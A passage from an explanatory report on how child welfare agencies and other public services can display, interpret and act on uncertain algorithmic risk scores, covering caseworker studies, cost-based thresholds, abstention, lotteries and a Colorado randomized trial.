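More detail about uncertainty can be harmful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people used a language model's answers to make decisions. When the display marked uncertainty word by word, people agreed with the AI more often but were no better at spotting its errors. When it marked the uncertainty of the relations stated in an answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, seemingly treating the marks as a substitute for checking. A county that color-codes each feature in a family's file by reliability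 might get the same result.

Showing people a track record may not be enough either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy, but only to 50 percent. If the AI did about as well on these questions, they would have done better by copying it. In the hospital study, confidence rose back to 4.44 when people saw last month's forecasts compared with what happened, but this wasn't clearly different from confidence in either of the other versions.

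Two studies that Rollwagen and colleagues review are more encouraging. In a skin cancer screening task, people adjusted their reliance on a model more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty as a frequency. In the other, 17 lay participants estimating house prices thought more carefully when they saw how uncertain the model was. Hullman and colleagues describe how people use sets of outcomes, but not whether the sets help. Some participants in an image-labeling study chose a label first, then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the labels in the set. Clinicians said they would use sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out.

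None of these experiments involved child welfare officials, and few tested professionals on tasks like their daily work. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, has registered a randomized trial of whether showing uncertainty helps clinicians diagnose written cases. Until there is a similar trial with hotline screeners, a county should test a new display on its own screeners by asking them what it means and what they would do next.

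### What caseworkers did with scores in the middle

The closest look at officials using such a display comes from Douglas County. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, *Sociological Science*, January 2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 referrals. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the tool's score. The teams that could see it first discussed the referral and reached an initial view, then opened the score. The screen showed a number from 1 to 20 and the predicted removal rate at each number.

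The caseworkers had three hours of training, but some admitted they hadn't read the materials or didn't understand what the scores meant. They talked about the scores but never about the removal rates. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly dismissed those in between, which one caseworker described as "useless". Another called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and a team unsure about a complex referral got an 8 and found it no help.

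An extreme score usually didn't change the decision. Caseworkers took the score as confirmation if it matched the team's view, and looked for reasons the tool might be wrong if it didn't. One team dismissed a referral with a score of 19 because the parents' substance use was in the past and the agency had already investigated it. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. In both, with scores of 16 and 20, the team decided to act on a report it had been about to dismiss.

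They also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. It is compatible with the odds of an investigation falling by more than half, or rising by about 80 percent, as the score increases from 5 to 15. The recordings also come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching.

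Were they right to ignore the middle? That depends on how far a score should move somebody who has already heard the allegation. If the score and the allegation are independent evidence, then

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{r/(1-r)}{\bar r/(1-\bar r)}$$

where r is the removal rate at that score and r̄ is the average rate for all referrals. A score whose removal rate equals the average changes nothing, so ignoring it is correct.

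But the average risk may not be in the middle of the scale. In Douglas County, every score below 9 meant a risk of less than 5 percent. Suppose the average was 10 percent and the allegation alone suggested a risk of 30 percent. A score of 8 should then lower the team's estimate to 17 percent or less, while a 20 should raise it to about 67 percent. The 20 is more informative, as the caseworkers thought, but the 8 is informative too. The team that disregarded it probably did so because 8 out of 20 looks like "somewhere in the middle."

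Another reason to be wary of middling scores is that they may depend more on the choice of model. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a selective US university that gives its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They built two models of similar accuracy that differed only in the years of past applications used to train them. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants, and their scores differed most often in the middle of the scale.

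Some of this pattern comes from the scale itself. A score of 1 or 10 can move in only one direction, and many applicants in the middle may have such similar chances that a small change in the estimate shifts their rank. It is therefore sensible to ignore the difference between a 5 and a 6, but a 5 is still informative because it distinguishes the applicant from those with a 10.

Lee and colleagues also randomized which model's score the officers saw. Where the models disagreed, 4.4 percent of applicants got in when the officers saw the higher score, compared with 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the data also can't rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would be a quarter of such an applicant's chance of admission. The officers didn't know that a second model disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show what they would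 have done if they had known.

The simplest improvement for a hotline would be to replace the score with the removal rate. Douglas County already displayed the rates, but it put them next to a dial showing the score in large type, and the caseworkers talked about the score.

### Would showing doubt do more harm than good?

Officials might trust a tool less once they see how uncertain it is, and then lose the benefit of a ranking better than their own. Slides from a talk at UBC Sauder (2023), a Canadian business school, cite studies on both sides. Some suggest that experts seem more credible when they give overly precise forecasts, while others find that giving a range does no harm and sometimes helps.

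The newer evidence doesn't show a collapse in trust. In the hospital study, the bands reduced confidence in decisions, but ratings of trust in the system didn't differ significantly. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate drop. Zhang and colleagues found that showing both kinds of uncertainty made experts more accurate and, on average, didn't change their other impressions of the results.

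Some loss of trust would also be justified. About 45 percent of the Allegheny children with the top score did not enter foster care, so a screener who had assumed that nearly all of them did should trust the score less on learning this. There is also little reason to protect confidence for its own sake, since Rollwagen and colleagues found no significant relationship between how confident their participants felt and how well they did.

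A more serious worry is that caseworkers would use warnings about uncertainty selectively. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a caseworker question a score that agreed with the team's view. If every screen carried the warning "this file may be incomplete," a team that had already decided to dismiss a referral could justify the decision by citing the warning against a score of 19, but overlook the same warning beside a score of 3.

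A specific note about missing facts is harder to misuse. If the screen shows that the risk is 4 percent with a grandparent and a steady job and 44 percent with neither, the team can't use the missing facts as a reason to lower the estimate without finding out more. The county could also show the missing facts before the score, so that teams judge how much they matter before knowing whether they want to discount the score. Afterwards, it could compare how often teams mention missing facts when they agree with the score and when they disagree. Nobody appears to have tested these measures at a hotline, but they would cost little to try.

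A missing score needs a clear label too. In Douglas County, the tool ran once a day, so some referrals that arrived after 5 p.m. had no score when the team met. The caseworkers guessed what the score would have been. A label such as "Not calculated: arrived after 5 p.m." would at least make clear that the blank had nothing to do with the family.

### What to tell the family

Parents have at least as much reason as officials to want to know what a score means. Some courts have ordered warnings to accompany risk scores, but those are for judges. A county that investigates a family partly because of a score could put it like this:

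> We used county records to help decide whether to visit you. Of 100 families with similar records, about 20 had a child placed in foster care within two years, and 80 did not. We cannot tell which group your family will be in. This number does not mean that you have harmed your child. We had no information about your work or about relatives who help you. You can ask to see the records we used and tell us if something is wrong.

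This gives the parents the frequency, the outcome it refers to and the gaps in their file. "Your family has a 20 percent risk" would be shorter, but it could lead them to confuse an average with an individual, as the experts did. "17 out of 20" on its own would be worse, since most parents would probably read it as an accusation.

Parents are also often the best source of the facts a file lacks. The county usually can't ask them before it decides whether to investigate, because asking would warn them, and that could endanger a child if the allegation is true. But it can correct the record afterwards, which matters if somebody reports the family again.

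The letter could cause problems. In Allegheny, investigators don't see the score, so that it won't influence their findings, but a parent who has the letter may show it to them. The county could avoid this by sending the letter after the investigation ends. Parents who learn that treatment at a public clinic counts toward a score may also stay away from the clinic. Keeping the features secret wouldn't prevent this harm, since rumors about what the county tracks could have the same effect. The risk is a better reason to leave such a feature out of the model than to leave it out of the letter.

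## Decision rules that allow for uncertainty

An official who knows that a family's risk is 20 percent still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. The answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Turning costs into a threshold

Suppose a county can either investigate a family or leave it alone. Let C₁ be the cost of a needless investigation and C₂ the cost of missing a child who needed protection. If the family's risk is p, investigating has an average cost of (1 − p)C₁ and leaving the family alone has an average cost of pC₂. Investigating is therefore better when

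$$p>\frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold for investigating is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. A ratio of four gives a threshold of 20 percent, as in a medical example in *Fairness On The Ground* (2021).

That difference matters a lot in the earlier example of 10,000 families, of whom a quarter had a risk of 4 percent, half had 16 percent and a quarter had 44 percent. The county would investigate 7,500 families at a threshold of 10 percent, but only 2,500 at 20 percent. Improving the model would not determine which threshold the county should use.

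If an agency never discusses how serious each kind of error is, its software may set the threshold by default. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) points out that ordinary logistic regression software treats both errors as equally serious, which is usually not what the people affected want. In that study, wrongly predicting that a defendant would miss a court date seemed worse than failing to predict a missed one, provisionally twice as bad. Under the formula, this ratio gives a threshold of 67 percent.

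The formula assumes that investigating a family in danger prevents all of the harm. If it prevented only a third, the county would gain 3 instead of 9 from each correct investigation, and the threshold would rise to 25 percent. A county that doesn't know how well its services work therefore can't be sure what its threshold should be. The formula is also based on harm to the child, while most tools estimate the chance of a removal.

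The predicted risks also have to be calibrated. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared scores from the state's Dropout Early Warning System with the outcomes of about 215,000 students. Among students with an 80 percent graduation rate, the predicted chance of graduating was about 35 percent for White students and closer to 60 percent for non-White students. Any cutoff between those two scores would flag the White students and miss non-White students who were equally at risk.

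Finally, an agency may not have enough staff to help everyone above the threshold. Wisconsin labels students high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating is clearly below 78.5 percent, a cutoff the state chose to balance the number of students in each category. If the cutoff reflected only how bad each error is, it would imply that failing to help a student who needs it is about 3.7 times as bad as helping one who doesn't. The state may not believe that, but it is useful to ask the people who chose the cutoff whether they do.

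### Who should set the costs?

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that a threshold reflects how the decision-maker values four outcomes: the two kinds of error and the two kinds of correct decision. Developers have no special knowledge of those values, so somebody who answers to the public, such as a county's elected leaders, should set them openly after hearing from parents and people who were in foster care.

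Most people would struggle to put a number on the harm of a missed case. They could more easily say how many of 20 families would have to need protection to justify investigating all 20. An answer of two gives a threshold of 10 percent. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) takes a similar approach, using questions about a scenario with randomly chosen numbers to find out how much a policymaker cares about equal error rates between two groups.

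The answers will differ, partly because the two errors harm different people. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) describes an incentive to intervene too often, because many small harms to separate individuals can seem easier to accept than one large harm to the whole community. This incentive is stronger in child welfare, where a child's death after a dismissed call may end careers, while few people outside the family hear about a needless investigation.

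Some people also reject weighing errors on a single scale. Needlessly detaining a defendant arguably violates a right as well as causing harm, and *Fairness in machine learning* leaves open how to weigh risks of harm against risks of violating rights. Parents could also say that an investigator who needlessly looks through their kitchen cupboards violates their rights. This is a good reason not to decide by the formula alone, but a county that investigates at 20 percent risk and not at 10 percent is still making a trade-off, even if it refuses to say how it weighs the errors.

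### When doubt about the risk matters

Suppose a needless investigation counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 9, so the threshold for investigating is a risk of 10 percent. A family is equally likely to have a risk of 5 percent or 25 percent, depending on a fact the county could look up. If the county has to decide now, it should investigate, because the average risk of 15 percent is above the threshold. Its expected loss is 0.85, because 85 of every 100 such investigations would be needless.

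If the county first finds out which risk applies, it can leave the family alone at 5 percent, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, and investigate at 25 percent, with an expected loss of 0.75. These average 0.60. The inquiry therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.25, and is worthwhile if the loss it causes is less than a quarter of the loss from a needless investigation.

Now suppose the county already knows that the family's risk is 15 percent, and the rest is chance. The expected loss of investigating is again 0.85, but there is nothing to find out that would lower it. In general, with L(a, r) as the expected loss from action a when the risk is r,

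$$\text{gain from knowing } r=\min_a E[L(a,r)]-E\big[\min_a L(a,r)\big]$$

The table adds two families from the earlier example whose files don't show whether a parent has a steady job.

| What the county knows | Best expected loss now | After the inquiry | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is 5 or 25 percent | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Risk is 15 percent, the rest is chance | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Grandparent nearby, job unknown: 4 or 16 percent | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
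| No grandparent nearby, job unknown: 16 or 44 percent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The family with no grandparent nearby has the widest range of possible risks, but asking about the job gains nothing because the county should investigate whatever the answer is. Uncertainty matters only if resolving it could change the decision. The same applies to model multiplicity. If two models estimate a family's risk at 16 and 44 percent, both estimates still lead to the same decision.

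An inquiry is also worth much less if it is unreliable. If a phone call to the school points to the correct risk only 80 percent of the time, the first family's risk is 9 percent after a reassuring call and 21 percent after a worrying one. The expected loss is then 0.80, only 0.05 lower than without the call.

### Gathering more facts

A county can use this calculation to decide which facts to look for. The best question may not be the one that most improves the model's accuracy, and it can cost little to ask. In the Dutch births challenge, asking people about their plans improved predictions more than 25 years of official records did.

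The main objection is that waiting for better information can be harmful. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) study this with a mathematical model in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*. In the model, each person has a fixed chance of "failing" in each period, for example by being evicted or dropping out of school, after which it is too late to help. The agency learns a little more about everyone in each period and can help a limited number of people.

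Suppose 50 tenants have a 30 percent chance of eviction each month and another 50 have a 2 percent chance. After three months, the agency knows much better which tenants are at high risk, but only about 17 of the 50 high-risk tenants still have their homes. The tenants who most needed help were also the easiest to identify at the start.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking of the people who remain can get worse even as the estimate of each person's risk improves. Another observation adds less benefit as time passes, and losing the riskiest people does more harm when risk is more unequal. The case for acting early is therefore stronger when inequality is high. It is also stronger when the budget is large, because an agency that can help many people has less need to choose precisely.

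These results are theoretical, and the model treats failure as permanent, whereas a family that loses its home may find another. The objection to delay is also much stronger against waiting a semester for more attendance records than against making a phone call the same afternoon. But an agency may not be able to tell whether waiting is worthwhile. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (2026) finds that uncertainty about the best time to act can persist no matter how many people the agency observes, because a short period of observation reveals only some features of how risk varies across the population, and those may not be enough to decide.

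### Better prediction or more capacity?

An agency can spend money on better predictions or on reaching more people. It can compare these options using a formula from Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues for the share of the worst-off people it would find with a given ranking. For example, the formula applies when an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population and can check a fifth of the people in it.

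| Starting R-squared | Share found now | If R-squared rises by 0.1 | If capacity rises from 20 to 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 46% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 100% | 96% |

Improving prediction helps more than expanding capacity when an agency has either no model or an almost perfect one. Having some model is much better than choosing at random, and an almost perfect system benefits most from removing its last errors. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues therefore call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". Most current systems fall between these extremes, where expanding capacity helps more.

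The *prediction-access ratio* is the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from an equally small increase in R-squared. In the middle row, the ratio is about 2.5 at the starting point, so spending on capacity brings more benefit for the money unless adding one percentage point of capacity costs more than about 2.5 times as much as raising R-squared by 0.01.

They also checked these results on German records covering 274,515 job seekers, about 15 percent of whom were unemployed for over a year. Their model had an R-squared of 0.15. To reach three quarters of the people at high risk, the employment agency would have to check about 40 percent of job seekers instead of 15 percent. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent fewer of the high-risk job seekers than the more complex model. An agency could make up for that by checking somewhat more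 people.

How an agency should divide its budget between surveys and payments depends on its goal. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* simulates a program in Ethiopia that pays poor households $100 a year and uses a $13 survey to find them. If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, a typical program that surveys 20 percent of households and pays 5 percent divides its budget about right. If money counts for more the poorer the household is, the same program should spend more on surveys and less on payments. Both goals can be described as "helping the poor", so an agency could easily choose one over the other without noticing.

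Both studies leave out any harm from false positives, so they are a better guide for offers of help than for investigations. If a missed case does nine times as much harm as a needless investigation, a county shouldn't investigate families with a risk below 10 percent, even if it has staff to spare.

### Withholding uncertain scores

Under *abstention*, a tool withholds its score when the prediction is too uncertain and leaves the decision to a person. This can save money if human review is inexpensive and accurate. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) tested a version that refers cases based on the costs of errors and human review. With costs of 1 for a false positive, 10 for a false negative and 0.5 for a review, the average cost per case was 0.313, compared with 0.510 for a cost-based threshold alone.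 This saving holds only if the review cost of 0.5 includes the cost of reviewers' mistakes.

How a tool measures uncertainty matters too. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyze a rule based on *entropy*, a standard measure that is highest when the predicted chance is 50 percent:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This would be a poor choice for a child welfare hotline. If the tool withheld scores with an entropy above 0.9, it would hide every risk between about 32 and 68 percent. In the example of 10,000 families, that would hide the scores of the families at 44 percent, the ones the county should be most certain about investigating. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a family whose risk nobody has worked out from one whose risk is known to be 44 percent.

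A rule based on the consequences of decisions would instead refer a case to a person when that person might improve the decision. To do so, the person must have facts the model lacks. Sargeant and colleagues note that someone deciding without the score has no better access to future outcomes than the model does.

Wisconsin's system has a mild form of abstention. It puts a margin of error around each student's score and labels the student "moderate risk" if the margin includes the cutoff. Schools should look at these students after the high-risk ones. But the margin is about 3 percentage points for nearly everyone, so the label identifies students close to the cutoff rather than students whose predictions are unusually uncertain.

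The most serious objection is that abstention can help some groups and harm others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let models abstain on some cases in five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose in all five. In one dataset, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent for the second-worst. In another, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because its wrong predictions for that group had the highest confidence scores. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) reports that, as a model predicting medical costs abstained more, it became more accurate for women, the majority in the data, and less accurate for men.

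One dataset that Jones and colleagues used contains chest X-rays of patients who may have fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. A child welfare model could make a similar mistake about the mother who paid for a private therapist. It would give her family a low score because her file is empty, and nothing in the file would trigger an abstention, so the family would not get the further review it needs.

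People whose scores the tool withholds may also lose out. Sargeant and colleagues describe a two-track process in which groups with thin records get slower and less consistent decisions. At worst, they get no service if staff treat a missing score as a sign that nothing is wrong. Allegheny investigated families without a score less often than those with a low one. An agency that lets a tool withhold scores should therefore decide in advance how to handle each case without one, and check which groups those cases come from.

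Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show every score and add a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. This avoids depriving anyone of the prediction, and they think it is easier to defend under UK discrimination law. However, they say it is uncertain whether the flag improves decisions.

### Milder action

Most agencies have more than two choices. Suppose a county can also offer a family a voluntary visit, that a needless offer costs 0.2, and that a visit to a family in danger prevents half of the harm. With the same costs of 1 and 9 as before, a visit is better than doing nothing if the risk is above about 4 percent, and an investigation is better than a visit if the risk is above about 15 percent.

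This makes the visit a good response to a middling risk, whether or not the county is certain of that risk. Uncertainty matters if the visit also provides information. For the family whose risk is either 5 or 25 percent, the expected loss falls from 0.85 to about 0.66 if the visit reveals which it is and the county investigates only at 25 percent. For a family known to be at 15 percent, the visit can't reveal anything more about the risk, and a visit and an investigation are about equally good. Starting with a step the county can build on or stop makes sense mainly when the county expects to learn something from it.

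Cen and Raghavan (2022) defend a related principle in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. They argue that when a decision could seriously harm somebody, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception to the rule, and inflict the harm only if sufficiently confident that the person is not. The principle fits a severe criminal sentence well. It gives less guidance at a child welfare hotline, where a county that spares the parents an investigation may harm the child.

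Milder action also reaches more people. In the example above, child welfare workers now visit families with a risk between 4 and 10 percent, who would otherwise have been left alone. Parents may not believe that they are free to refuse. If many of them feel threatened, the harm of a needless offer is much greater than 0.2, and the case for visits becomes weaker. If a child is in danger and the parent refuses a voluntary visit, the child is left without protection.

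### Lotteries near the threshold

If a program has 100 places, the difference between the 100th and 101st person on the ranked list is usually too small to be meaningful. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose a lottery in such cases, with better odds for people who appear to have greater need.

Jain and colleagues draw partly on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that if two people have equally strong claims to a kidney, giving each a chance is fairer than choosing one. If one claim is slightly stronger, it would be odd for the other person to have no chance. Jain and colleagues add that predictions overstate how much we know about whose claim is stronger. A fixed ranking also repeats its mistakes, so if several programs use similar models, the same person may just miss the cutoff every time.

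Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss data from 2003 about 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance. If a program selected the quarter with the highest predicted risk, about 63 percent of those selected would have stayed unemployed for at least a year. The researchers then gave half of the places to the people with the highest predictions and drew lots for the rest among people on either side of the cutoff. This lowered the share by only 0.8 percentage points. In a program with 2,500 places, 20 more places would go to people who would have found work within a year anyway.

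Another version uses model multiplicity. People get a place if all 11 retrained models put them in the top quarter, and everyone else's odds depend on how many of the models put them there. With random forests, the program distributed 32 percent of its places by lottery and lost only 0.2 points.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery would be very unfair if a person with a weak claim beat someone in desperate need. Jain and colleagues accept this, so they limit the lottery to people near the cutoff. They also reject lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant should be judged on the facts and not in comparison with others. The same reasoning counts against drawing lots to decide which parents to investigate, but not against a lottery for places in a parenting program or for housing support.

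An agency that allocates some of a program's places by lottery can learn whether the program works, which may be a more persuasive reason to use lotteries than the argument about claims. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (Wilder and Welle, 2024) shows how to do this with little loss to the people in greatest need. Welle works for Allegheny County's Department of Human Services.

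Under their method, everybody has some chance of getting the service, and people in greater need have a higher chance. If outcomes vary equally with and without the service, the number of people needed to measure its average effect is roughly proportional to

$$E\left[\frac{1}{q(X)}+\frac{1}{1-q(X)}\right]$$

where q(X) is the chance that a person with features X gets the service. A coin flip for everyone gives 4, the lowest possible value. If everyone has an 80 percent chance, the value is 6.25, so the agency needs about 1.6 times as many people. If the chance is 100 percent for some people, the agency has nobody to compare them with and can't learn the effect for them at all.

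On data from real services in Allegheny, designs of this kind often kept 90 percent of the value of giving the service to those in greatest need, while requiring less than twice as many people as an ordinary randomized trial. The objection is that some people in great need will miss out. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the agency already knows. If it has no good evidence that a program works, it can't be sure that the people who miss out are losing anything. Without such evidence, the county also can't set its threshold properly, as the example of an investigation that prevents only a third of the harm showed.

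### Helping everyone in a group

Individual predictions may be unnecessary if an agency can find a group, such as a school or a neighborhood, in which many people need help. Perdomo and colleagues tested this in Wisconsin, where the warning system ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 80 percent. About 97 percent of the students it labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 percent of those it labeled high-risk.

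It is less clear whether the warnings helped anyone. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, who should be nearly identical apart from the label. Those labeled high risk had a graduation rate about 5 percentage points higher, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2 to 12, so the true effect could be zero. One possible reason for the lack of a clear effect is that a score helps a student only if someone acts on it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did.

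Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models. The first used everything available about each student, while the second used only facts about schools and districts, such as class size and local income. For each model, they looked at the 11 percent of students with the highest predicted risk, the share the state labels high-risk. Of the students identified by the first model, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those identified by the second.

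They conclude that targeting schools would have raised the state's graduation rate just as much. If help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any student who wasn't already almost certain to graduate, either list leads to roughly 360 more graduates a year, out of about 65,000 students per grade. Targeting schools is also cheaper, easier to explain, and allows help that can't be given to one student alone, such as smaller classes.

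The conclusion depends on that assumption about the help. If the help benefits only students who would otherwise fail to graduate, the better list is the one that includes more of them. The individual list includes 39 such students per 100 and the other list includes 32, so individual prediction finds over a fifth more. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between types of students, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference.

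School-level targeting also misses struggling students in good schools. About 10 percent of all students had less than a 90 percent chance of graduating according to the individual model but were not on the school-level list. Perdomo and colleagues reply that good schools have more staff time for these students.

The Wisconsin researchers warn against applying their result to places with a very different makeup, because the state's school districts are highly segregated by income and race, and five schools account for 10 percent of its dropouts. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) summarizes a model by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt that supports this caution. In the model, individual targeting outperforms group targeting only if inequality between groups is low and the budget is high. But the paper points out that the model lets an agency skip the best-off people even when it isn't targeting individuals,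 while real canvassers knock on every door. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* cites a study of eviction prevention in which targeting individuals did substantially better than targeting neighborhoods. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends the same model to agencies with limited data, including limits set to protect privacy. Group targeting is attractive for these agencies because it doesn't require records on individuals.

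An agency can also offer help to everyone instead of targeting it. In the example from the beginning, a tool flagged 225 of 1,000 families and found 35 of the 50 that would have the event. Offering help to all 1,000 would reach the other 15 but add 760 needless offers. If a missed case counts as a loss of 9 and help prevents half of that loss, the extra offers are worthwhile when each needless one counts as a loss of less than about 0.09, a hundredth of the loss from a missed case. That might be true of a leaflet or a phone line, and perhaps of a nurse's visit that most new parents welcome. It could never be true of an investigation, so a county that offers help to every family still needs a rule for deciding which hotline calls to investigate.

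## What human judgement adds to an uncertain score

Most agencies leave the final decision about a hotline call to a person, and many people see this as the remedy for an uncertain score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes the idea as leaving room for human discretion to "fill in the gaps in data".

Workers can improve on an uncertain score only if they know relevant facts that the model lacks and can tell when the score is wrong. Their own mistakes must also not cancel out what they add.

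### What a screener knows that the model doesn't

The most important thing a screener knows is what the caller just said. The tool that Grimon and Mills studied in *Better Together?* uses a family's history but nothing from the current allegation. It therefore gives a child with no history a low score even if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. It also gives a child with a long history a high score even if the caller describes something that isn't abuse or neglect under state law.

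Workers can also look for new facts. In Allegheny, a supervisor who thinks the evidence is too thin can have the screener phone the person who made the report, according to Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What’s Similar?*

Suppose the score puts a group of families at a 16 percent risk. A missed case is again nine times as bad as a needless investigation, so the county should investigate when the risk is above 10 percent. Going by the score alone, it would investigate all of these families, with an expected loss of 0.84 for each. But half the calls are alarming, and those families have a 26 percent risk, while the rest have a 6 percent risk. A screener who can tell the two kinds of call apart investigates only the families with alarming calls, and the average loss falls to 0.64.

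Adding what the screener hears to the score cuts the loss by almost a quarter, though it makes the families hardly more predictable. The average squared error drops only from 0.134 to 0.124, and 74 of every 100 families with an alarming call still have no child removed. The information from the call is valuable because it moves some families across the threshold. For the same reason, a weak score can help a screener who has already heard the call.

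The benefit depends on how well the screener sorts the calls. The table shows the average loss if the screener investigates the families whose calls seem alarming and dismisses the rest.

| Calls the screener sorts correctly | Actual risk of the dismissed families | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 8% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.84 |
| 70% | 12% | 0.94 |
| 50% (guessing) | 16% | 1.14 |

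A screener who is right about 80 percent of the calls does no better than a county that investigates everyone in the group. One who is right about 70 percent does worse, even with information that the model lacks.

Even a perfect screener knows only what is knowable on the day of the call. Screeners can make up for facts missing from the score, but they can't foresee later events such as the death of Bella's father.

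### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested whether people make better decisions with a score than without one. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about six workers in a large Colorado county met on weekday mornings to decide which referrals to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children and randomly assigned their households to two groups, one whose scores the team could see and one whose scores stayed hidden. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

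Vaithianathan's research center, not either author, built the tool. The center also handled the random assignment. A coding error affected the assignment of a small number of families, and the analysis corrects for this error.

Because removals partly reflect the agency's own decisions, Grimon and Mills measured success with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose scores the team could see had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent, so the score may have made no difference to injuries.

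The January 2025 version reported a fall of 29 percent, based on 3,431 children who had apparently entered the trial early enough for a longer follow-up. The newer version uses all 4,681 because the authors had not registered the narrower sample in advance. They argue that the full sample probably understates the benefit, since children who entered late had little time to go to the hospital before the records ended. That is plausible, but the newer version's 21 percent is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on a choice the authors could have made after seeing the results.

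The paper's main outcome is an index of six kinds of hospital visit that research has linked to maltreatment. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the team could see the score (p = 0.046), which is only just significant. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers specified their hospital outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records. They did not specify how they would combine those outcomes. The plan also did not include the analysis behind the most striking result, a 60 percent drop in the share of children with extremely high values on the index.

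It is unclear how the score helped, because the teams didn't investigate high-scoring children more often than before. They still investigated about 30 percent of referrals, and a child's score was almost unrelated to the chance of an investigation, whether or not the team could see it. Yet the teams seem to have chosen better. When the team had seen the score, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent when it hadn't. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm afterwards.

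Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which let them concentrate on the call. Teams that could see the score wrote more often in their notes about siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. About half of the referrals had notes containing a question mark or a word such as "unclear", and almost all of the reduction in harm was among these referrals.

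If this explanation is right, a score can be useful even when it is a poor predictor of what will happen to a particular child. But the findings don't rule out the possibility that any score would have had the same effect by reminding teams to consider the family's history. A county could test this by giving some teams a one-page summary of the history with no prediction. If the summary worked as well as the score, the county could avoid many of the problems of scoring families.

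The trial provides weaker evidence about particular groups. Without the score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. With it, these gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller, but the estimates of these reductions are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result here, which the authors have since traced to an error in how their statistical software handled the test.

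The effect on investigations of Black children looks larger. Among children with below-average scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated when the team couldn't see the score, and about equally likely when it could. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

### Would the score have done better alone?

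The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores.

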